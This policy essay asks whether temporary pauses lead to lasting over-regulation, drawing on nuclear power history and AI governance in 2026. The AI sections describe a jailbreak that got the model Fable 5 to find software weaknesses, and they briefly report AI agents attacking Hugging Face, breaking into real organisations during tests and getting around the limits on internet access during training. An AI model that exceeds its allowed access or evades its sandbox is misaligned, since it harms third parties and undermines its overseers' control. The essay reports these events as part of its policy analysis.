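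### How far the comparison with AI goes

All four activities differ from AI in ways that could change the result. Recombinant DNA research in 1974 involved a small community of scientists who mostly depended on public grants and had no products to sell yet. They could agree on a pause without giving up much, and their funders could enforce the guidelines by threatening to withdraw their grants. Frontier AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars and do not need grants.

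Gain-of-function research also depends on public money. The U.S. Government policy states that stopping privately funded experiments would take further legislation. An AI pause would need legislation covering private work from the start, so Congress would probably write more of the rules than it did for either kind of biology. If so, the loosening of the 1970s guidelines is a less reassuring precedent than it first appears.

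European countries could refuse to grow GM crops and still buy food from countries that grew them. Refusing cost their farmers and seed companies some income, but no government thought that falling behind in maize would endanger national security. Governments do worry that falling behind in AI would, which would make an AI pause harder to agree on and to keep going for decades.

Drilling was an established technology, and engineers could study one accident to learn what went wrong. The wells were much the same when work resumed, so rules written during the suspension still fitted them. After a pause, AI companies might quickly build systems unlike any the rule-writers had been able to test. The pressure to resume would also differ, because oil stays in the ground during a pause, while an AI company could lose its lead to a foreign rival.

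Four cases are too few to estimate how often temporary pauses become permanent. These are also famous examples, chosen because they left a clear record and because people on both sides already argue about them. Even if they were a random sample, two clean endings out of four would be compatible with a true rate of clean endings anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 20 clean endings in a random sample of 40, the range would narrow to about 34 to 66 per cent.

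A fair sample would select pauses without regard to how they turned out. It could include every moratorium that a chosen group of legislatures and agencies declared between 1970 and 2015, even minor, forgotten ones on fishing, building permits or medical procedures. Many of those probably expired on time and left little trace, while a pause that became a ban stays in the news, so famous cases may exaggerate the risk of permanence. A sample could also understate that risk, because people may come to think of a pause that never ended as an ordinary ban and leave it out.

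For each pause, researchers would record the end condition officials first announced and the date the activity actually became possible again. They would need that date because the official end date can mislead, as it does for drilling permits in 2011 and for European crops since 2004. Judging the rules is harder. Assessors would need standards fixed in advance, such as the number of accidents, the cost of complying and the number of useful projects that never went ahead. Ideally, they would not know whether a pause had come before the rules they were judging.

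Researchers would also need to study similar scares that did not lead to a pause. Europe's offshore directive and America's treatment of GM crops are two such cases. Without them, researchers could not separate the effects of a pause from those of the accident or public anger that led to it. Nuclear power is often cited as another example of a pause that left bad rules, but it is one only if a pause came before the rules.

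## Whether pauses caused the strict regulation of nuclear power

American regulators twice stopped licensing nuclear reactors in the 1970s, once because of a court ruling and once because of a meltdown. Reactors became more expensive after each halt, and opponents of an AI pause often cite nuclear power as a technology that never recovered from frightened regulators. But the ruling and the meltdown would each probably have brought stricter rules even if licensing had continued. California and Germany are more direct tests of a pause's effect on regulation, because each set a condition or a date for ending its pause.

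### The licensing halt after Calvert Cliffs

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator, utilities bought four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had experience running a reactor much larger than 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's caseload grew about 600 per cent while its regulatory staff grew about 50 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. A construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970.

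The larger reactors also raised new safety problems. If the core melted, it might break through the containment building, so emergency cooling had to work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 per cent of the water ran out through a broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the AEC was worried enough to hide the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

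On 23 July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act had been in force since January 1970, but the AEC had barred its hearing boards from considering environmental questions in cases that began before March 1971. The court ordered the agency to consider the environment at every stage. The AEC stopped issuing most licences while it rewrote its rules.

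Accounts differ on how long the halt lasted. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* gives 17 months, ending in May 1972, but the ruling came only ten months before that date, so something else must have caused part of the delay. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* gives two years. The magazine *Resources* reported that builders could mostly keep working during the halt. The halt also did not deter utilities from ordering reactors. They ordered about 40 in 1973, a record, and at the end of that year the country had 199 in operation, under construction or under contract.

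The Breakthrough Institute calculates that reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25 per cent more than those finished before the ruling. This is the best evidence that the halt did lasting damage. But the court had ordered the environmental reviews, so the AEC would have had to introduce them even if it had kept issuing licences. The AEC was also already making builders alter unfinished plants to meet new safety requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*.

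### Three Mile Island

Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, and the NRC started work in January 1975. Astral Codex Ten claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since then, because the NRC prevented anyone from building a nuclear plant until 2023. Both the claim about accidents and the claim about construction are wrong.

On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The NRC calls it the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. There was no major release of dangerous radiation, and the two million people within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the dose of a chest X-ray. Alexander's claim is therefore defensible only if he meant an accident that harmed the public.

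Utilities also finished dozens of reactors after 1975, including 51 that were under construction at the time of the accident. The NRC itself had issued construction permits for some of these, such as Palo Verde in Arizona. Heninger's version, which counts only plants begun after 1978, is accurate. The correction weakens Alexander's picture of a regulator that blocks good and bad things alike, because in its first four years the NRC allowed a lot of construction and failed to prevent a meltdown.

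After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped licensing new reactors. It allowed one to begin low-power tests in February 1980 and issued a full-power licence that August. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 others. The NRC also introduced stricter rules on operator training, emergency planning and small equipment failures like the one that had started the accident. These rules also applied to reactors that were already running. The accident can explain why those reactors faced stricter rules, but the licensing halt cannot, since most of them had stayed open.

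The halt may still have made the rules easier to impose. A utility with a nearly finished reactor and large debts could not sell power from it until the NRC gave its approval, so the utility had little choice but to accept new conditions.

The NRC also tightened its rules after an accident that did not lead it to halt licensing. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged the control cables. The NRC introduced fire-protection rules over the next few years while it continued to license other reactors. In a comment on Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a former NRC project manager recalls that these rules hit the industry very hard.

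### How much of the cost came from safety rules

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the most widely cited study of reactor costs. It compares the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. A reactor's overnight cost is what it would have cost if it had been built instantly, with no interest to pay.

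American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that the accident had a distinctive effect on costs. But costs were already rising fast. The Cato Institute reports that they rose by 190 per cent across the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

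The 2.8 figure probably overstates the effect of the new rules, because the projects it compares already differed. Of the reactors begun in the early 1970s, the ones that went smoothly were more likely to open before March 1979, and those still unfinished included many that were already in trouble. Some builders also kept costs much lower than others under the same regulator. St Lucie 2 in Florida, begun in 1977, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, while the most expensive reactors of the period cost nearly $11,000.

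*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) argues that comparisons of reactor costs should include interest. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest, and the utility spends the money evenly and borrows at 10 per cent. The total comes to about $1.3 billion if construction takes 5 years and about $1.9 billion if it takes 12. The paper is right that overnight costs, which exclude interest, leave out a lot, but the omitted interest is largely the cost of delay. Regulators caused some of that delay, so including interest could make regulation look more expensive.

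Their other main objection, which is more damaging, is that the study's own data undermine its conclusion that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Koomey and colleagues point out that in the data Lovering and her colleagues used, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country. South Korea was the exception, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They add that the French figures omitted about €33 billion of a total of €106 billion. French costs rose even though France had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, so a reactor programme can become much more expensive without one.

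*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard design, a large Westinghouse reactor, into 61 categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase in cost came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The Institute for Progress cites this figure in arguing that growing regulation made labour more expensive. But 72 per cent is not the share due to regulation, because the database behind it attributes the extra work partly to new safety rules and partly to badly timed engineering, rework and low morale.

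Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much of the cost increase came from safety rules, but only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They calculated how much each change in thickness, materials, wages and productivity added to the building's cost between 1976 and 2017, then used engineering knowledge, patents and journal articles to decide what caused each change. About 30 per cent of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction.

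The 30 per cent figure covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so it should not be applied to a whole reactor. It could also be too low for that building, because Westinghouse changed the building's design partly for safety, and the researchers counted those changes as research and development. On the other hand, some of the waste on building sites had little to do with safety. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and they blamed 27 per cent of the lost time on missing materials and tools.

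### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Higher costs for unfinished reactors do not explain why utilities stopped ordering new ones. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to a handful in 1975, and the last came in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, reports that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979.

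Much of the explanation is that people bought less electricity than utilities had expected. Demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and growth later slowed to around 3 per cent. Over ten years, 7 per cent growth doubles demand while 3 per cent growth raises it by about a third, so a utility that had planned for a doubling needed only about a third of the new capacity it had planned. In 1975 utilities had a reserve of 35 per cent above peak demand, compared with the 15 to 20 per cent they usually aim for. Interest rates then reached about 20 per cent around 1980, a serious problem for companies borrowing to build plants that would earn nothing for a decade.

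Rules were also multiplying. The number of regulatory guides, which tell builders what the regulator will accept, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures Pielke takes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. Most of the increase came between the two licensing halts. Some of the guides applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A utility deciding whether to order a reactor in 1976 therefore had to worry about weak demand and about rules that might change before the plant opened.

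*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) blames the Three Mile Island accident for turning the public against nuclear power and ending the growth of the American fleet. But reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident, so it cannot have caused that collapse. It probably contributed to later cancellations and may well have made a revival harder.

### Attempts to loosen the rules

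Since 1979, governments have repeatedly tried to make American nuclear regulation less burdensome. In 1989, the NRC let utilities apply once for permission to both build and operate a reactor. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget sharply. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues for the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP), describes this as part of the agency's "near-death experience". The NRC introduced an inspection system in 2000 that concentrates on the most serious risks. According to EIRP (2026), Congress then raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of applications, but most of the expected plants were never built.

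Two reactors that did go ahead, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, used the single-step licence. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, faulty components and a workforce that had not built reactors recently. A simpler licence was evidently not enough to make a reactor cheap, at least after a gap of 30 years. The second reactor cost less than the first, which suggests that the builders were relearning how to build reactors.

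Congress loosened the law further with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. The act lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include the aim of not unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300. He gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its limits on low doses of radiation. The following month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, and critics accused him of undermining the agency's independence.

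The clearest result so far is faster reviews. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned Wyoming reactor in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. It will take much longer to find out whether reactors become cheaper, because developers have to build several first.

This record does not fit a strict version of the regulatory ratchet, because politicians of both parties voted to loosen the rules. But they did so 45 years after Three Mile Island, when electricity demand was rising again and many environmentalists had come to support nuclear power. If AI rules took that long to loosen, the change would come too late to help AI cure diseases in the next decade, as some people think it could.

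### California's pause

In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Legislators passed the law shortly before a referendum on a stricter measure, Proposition 15, which voters rejected by about two to one. The law exempted plants already under construction, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in 1985.

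The condition for ending the pause has not been met in 50 years. The California Energy Commission looked for an approved method of disposing of nuclear waste in 1978 and found none. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site of a permanent store for the waste, but Nevada fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it. California could do nothing about this because the decision was up to the federal government.

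The law led San Diego Gas & Electric to give up its planned Sundesert plant in 1978, after the company failed to get an exemption. It is hard to say what else the law prevented, since utilities in states without such a law also stopped ordering reactors that year. In 1983, the US Supreme Court upheld the law on the grounds that a state may refuse plants for economic reasons, although only the federal government can regulate their safety.

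California's legislators could have repealed the pause at any time. In 2022 they voted to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030 but left the ban on new plants in place. Four other states, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia, repealed or relaxed their restrictions between 2016 and 2022 without waiting for a permanent waste store. Those restrictions had been in place for 26 to 43 years.

Of the nuclear examples, California's is the closest to what Matthew Barnett fears, because the pause itself became a lasting ban. Legislators made this more likely by making the pause's end depend on another government solving a problem that nobody had solved, and by setting no date to reconsider it. An AI pause that lasted until new systems were proven safe would have the same weakness.

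### Germany's three months

Germany had decided to leave nuclear power long before Chancellor Angela Merkel announced the three-month moratorium that Barnett cites. It closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, twelve years after that announcement.

In 2002, a German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new nuclear plants and limited how much electricity each existing reactor could still produce. The limits corresponded to about 32 years of operation, so the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Merkel's government kept the phase-out but extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

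On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and caused three meltdowns. Within four days, Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months while experts checked the safety of all 17. At the end of March, the Greens won a state election in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost 60 years. An ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so by the end of 2022. The seven reactors never reopened, and neither did an eighth that was already out of service when they shut down. The final closures came a few months late because Russia had cut its gas supplies to Europe.

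This was a drastic change from the law of 2010, but the final date was almost the same as under the law of 2002. The seven oldest reactors had all started up by 1980, so most would have used up their allowance within a few years anyway. The moratorium gave the government time to organise a permanent reversal, and reactors that had already shut were probably easier to abandon. But opposition to nuclear power, which made the reversal popular, had been strong since the 1970s.

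The pause was also badly drafted. German courts later ruled that officials had unlawfully shut the Biblis plant under the moratorium, partly because they had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2021, the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. A hasty pause can therefore be legally weak and still have permanent effects.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures. They used hourly data on German power plants to train a model that predicted how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version they published in 2022 put it at €3 billion to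 €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

These are harms of closing working reactors early, and they are large enough to matter in any argument about over-regulation. The moratorium is responsible for only some of them, because several of the reactors would have closed under the 2002 law during the years that Jarvis and his colleagues studied, and coal would have replaced some of their output in that case too. The pause is to blame for more of the deaths if Merkel's extension would have survived without the moratorium than if Fukushima and the next election would have ended it anyway.

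### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | What it explains best | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | American rules on fire and operator training, and Germany's reversal in 2011 | Slower permits and rising costs before 1975 |
| Courts | Environmental reviews after 1971 | Most of the safety rules |
| Economics | The collapse in American orders after 1973 | Rebuilding finished work to meet new rules |
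| Public opposition | Germany's 2002 law and much of California's | Why costs rose so differently at plants under the same regulator |
| Pauses | California's long ban on new plants | Strict rules for reactors that never stopped running |

Most of the strict safety rules in the United States probably came from accidents and from the discovery that large reactors posed problems small ones had not. The timing of the rise in costs supports this. Lang (2017) found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, in the earlier cases before either American halt. Orders fell more because of economics than because of regulation. The licensing halts seem to have added delay and some pressure to comply, but no study has measured how much.

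Researchers could get closer to an answer by using the NRC's records to list every requirement it introduced between 1965 and 1990, with its date, what prompted it and what it cost. If the halts made the rules stricter, requirements written during a halt should be more expensive than those written after comparable incidents that didn't lead to a halt, such as the one at Browns Ferry. Researchers could also use builders' records of each change to an unfinished plant to check whether regulators had ordered the work or the builder was correcting a mistake.

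In the late 2000s, when utilities applied to build more than 20 reactors, some states had a moratorium on new reactors and others did not. If similar utilities applied much less often in states with a moratorium, after allowing for electricity demand and local opinion, the moratoriums probably kept reactors out. Weak demand or high costs would be a better explanation if hardly anyone applied in comparable states without a moratorium either.

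## What regulation AI has received without a general pause

No government imposed a general pause on AI in 2026, so the rules American companies faced that year are direct evidence of how AI is regulated without one. The federal government forced one company to withdraw a model and asked another to delay one, though its official position was that companies needed no permission to release anything. States wrote binding laws more carefully, but none of those laws gave officials comparable power to stop a model.

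### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer networks. If a request to Fable 5 looked like it might help a hacker, smaller AI systems called classifiers stopped Fable 5 from answering and passed the request to an older model. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

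At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, including Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

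The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used one to get Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

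*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later, reports that three less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same weaknesses when Anthropic tested them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

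The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any company could release a new model. Matthew Barnett raised the same problem with a pause that lasts until a system is proven safe. Officials applied something close to that standard to one company, without a pause.

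### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while Dario Amodei kept out of the talks to reduce friction. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

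In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Officials are unlikely to hear much about these blocked requests, as the theory of unequal blame would predict. Noqta, a Tunisian website, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if "circumstances change".

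Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. That measure is sensible, but a company in a dispute with its regulator helped design a scale that makes its own case look minor. Large firms can shape the rules this way with or without a pause.

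### An old law and a new product

A law firm's alert on Mondaq called the order the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

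Lawyers doubted that this power covered Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Fable 5's users also receive only its answers, not the model, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

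Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, presumably because members thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

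Will Rinehart feared hasty new rules that did not fit AI, but in June 2026 officials, lacking a better law from Congress, used an old one that fit poorly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to use only private orders to single companies.

Private orders also make favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

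### The request to OpenAI

The government soon intervened with another company, though more gently. On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. Axios's source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. This suggests officials were worried about a level of capability, not only about Anthropic.

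OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, and said this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default. The company gave the government customers' names and received feedback on them, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman told Axios that the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and praised the officials' technical ability (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

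Officials gave conflicting descriptions of their own power. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a post by Lutnick saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI had neither needed nor received permission. OpenAI could probably have legally refused the request, but refusing would have been risky because Commerce had shut down its main rival's newest product two weeks earlier.

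### Executive Order 14409

The White House official relied on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

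Section 3(c) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, which is how the official described the order to Axios. The section does not create a power to license models, but another section preserves any powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, Commerce used one of those powers to require a licence.

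Axios reports that the order was delayed for weeks because officials disagreed about how strict and how compulsory the programme should be. The law firm Pillsbury says officials reportedly edited the order to address the industry's concerns. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order builds significant institutions, though it is voluntary in form. If Congress passed a law allowing it, a later president could make the review compulsory and would already have testers and procedures ready.

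For now, the review has obvious gaps. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies can decline to take part and that the order neither defines a covered model nor provides new money. The administration discussed a draft of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, three days after the deadline for completing it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would see its details. There is a case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because attackers could learn from them, but it is much harder to justify secrecy about how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result.

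Executive rules on AI have also been easy to remove. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's export rule for chips and model weights, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. These reversals and the quick end of the Fable 5 controls are evidence against the strict view that regulation only ever tightens. But they all depended on officials' discretion, which had also allowed Commerce to shut down a model in one evening.

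### What the interventions of June prove

Opponents of a pause can reasonably cite Fable 5 as a warning. Officials acted suddenly, gave little explanation, and may have misjudged the danger. A pause law would give officials like these power over every developer, possibly for years. In Fable's case, they had to deal with a large company whose customers wanted the product back. Under a pause, the blocked systems would not yet have any users.

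Supporters can reply that the government already had this power, or behaved as if it did, without a pause. A law that defined which models officials could stop, made them give reasons and allowed an appeal would have treated Anthropic better. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day of the order, saying in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in statute.

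Both arguments are sound, but the opponents' is stronger on disruption. Suppose the government suspended a model at one of five leading companies four times a year, for 18 days each time. On average, each company would lose about 14 days of sales of its newest model every year (4 × 18 ÷ 5). A one-year pause on new releases would delay every company by 365 days. During its actual suspension, Anthropic could also continue training models, although its foreign employees lost access to the two it had just released.

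Counting days of lost sales leaves out the harm from uncertainty. A company that can lose its main product on a Friday evening has a reason to please whoever is in office, and the public cannot tell whether its caution is about safety or politics. This harm is hard to measure, but any comparison with a pause should count it against the baseline of no general pause.

### State laws and the White House accord

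California wrote its rules more slowly. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the law. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

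New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law.

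California did roughly what Phil Aroneanu hopes Congress would do during a pause. It took a year, consulted experts and wrote a more careful law, SB 53, while companies kept developing AI at full speed. The law's revenue limit spares most small firms the heaviest costs. This is the best American evidence that legislators can write decent rules without a pause. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and California's lawmakers have not shown that they could agree as easily on when to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

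The federal government has resisted some state rules. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, regulation without a pause could become weaker in 2027, even though more Americans want regulation.

The White House accord of 29 September added little that anyone could enforce. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board to oversee AI safety. If a company ignored the accord, the government could criticise it publicly but could not take it to court for doing so.

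| Measure | Binding? | How officials produced it | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Weeks of argument within the administration | No |
| Fable 5 directive | Yes | A private letter to one company | Yes, it cut off foreign nationals and in practice everyone |
| GPT-5.6 request | No | Talks with one company | Only if the company agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A veto, an expert report and a new bill | No, but it allows fines |
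| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | A bill that the governor then softened | No, but it allows fines |
| White House accord | No | An agreement with six companies | No |

Only one of these measures legally forced a company to withdraw a model, and it had the least procedure behind it. If nothing changes, officials who face a dangerous model in 2027 will have to choose between asking the company to cooperate voluntarily and stretching the export rules again.

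### The companies' pauses and their calls for law

The companies also restrained themselves. On 18 August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

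OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing three days later. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used outside tools, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published proposals for binding limits.

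Anthropic asked for a legal power to block dangerous models in its statement of 12 June, and Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had made the same case in an essay a few days earlier. This was at least two months before Anthropic announced any pause, so pausing was not what made it want a law that would bind its rivals. Losing its newest models for 18 days probably made a predictable legal process more attractive to it.

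OpenAI's case is less clear. In June it wanted a repeatable process for releasing models, but did not say the process should be compulsory. Between then and September, its agents attacked another company, it paused some of its training, and it came under much more political pressure. Any of these could have changed its position. A delay evidently does not always lead a company to support limits. Meta also delayed a model over safety concerns, yet Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down.

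The pauses did not bring harsh federal regulation either. Congress had passed no binding safety law by December, and the accord was weaker than what OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for. This is mild evidence against the view that any pause would lead to many bad rules. However, these pauses lasted only weeks and no government had to enforce them, so they give little evidence of what officials would do with a law that stopped the whole industry.

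### The November elections

The elections of 3 November made stricter rules more likely, with or without a pause. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. Since the poll combined the two subjects, a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer. Politicians could therefore respond with rules that do nothing about dangerous models, as Anton Leicht would expect.

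Local governments have already restricted data centres for reasons unrelated to frontier safety. The city council of St Charles, Missouri, voted in August 2025 to stop considering new ones for a year, after residents objected to a large project near the city's water supply. Like the data-centre moratorium bill, such votes limit construction rather than training.

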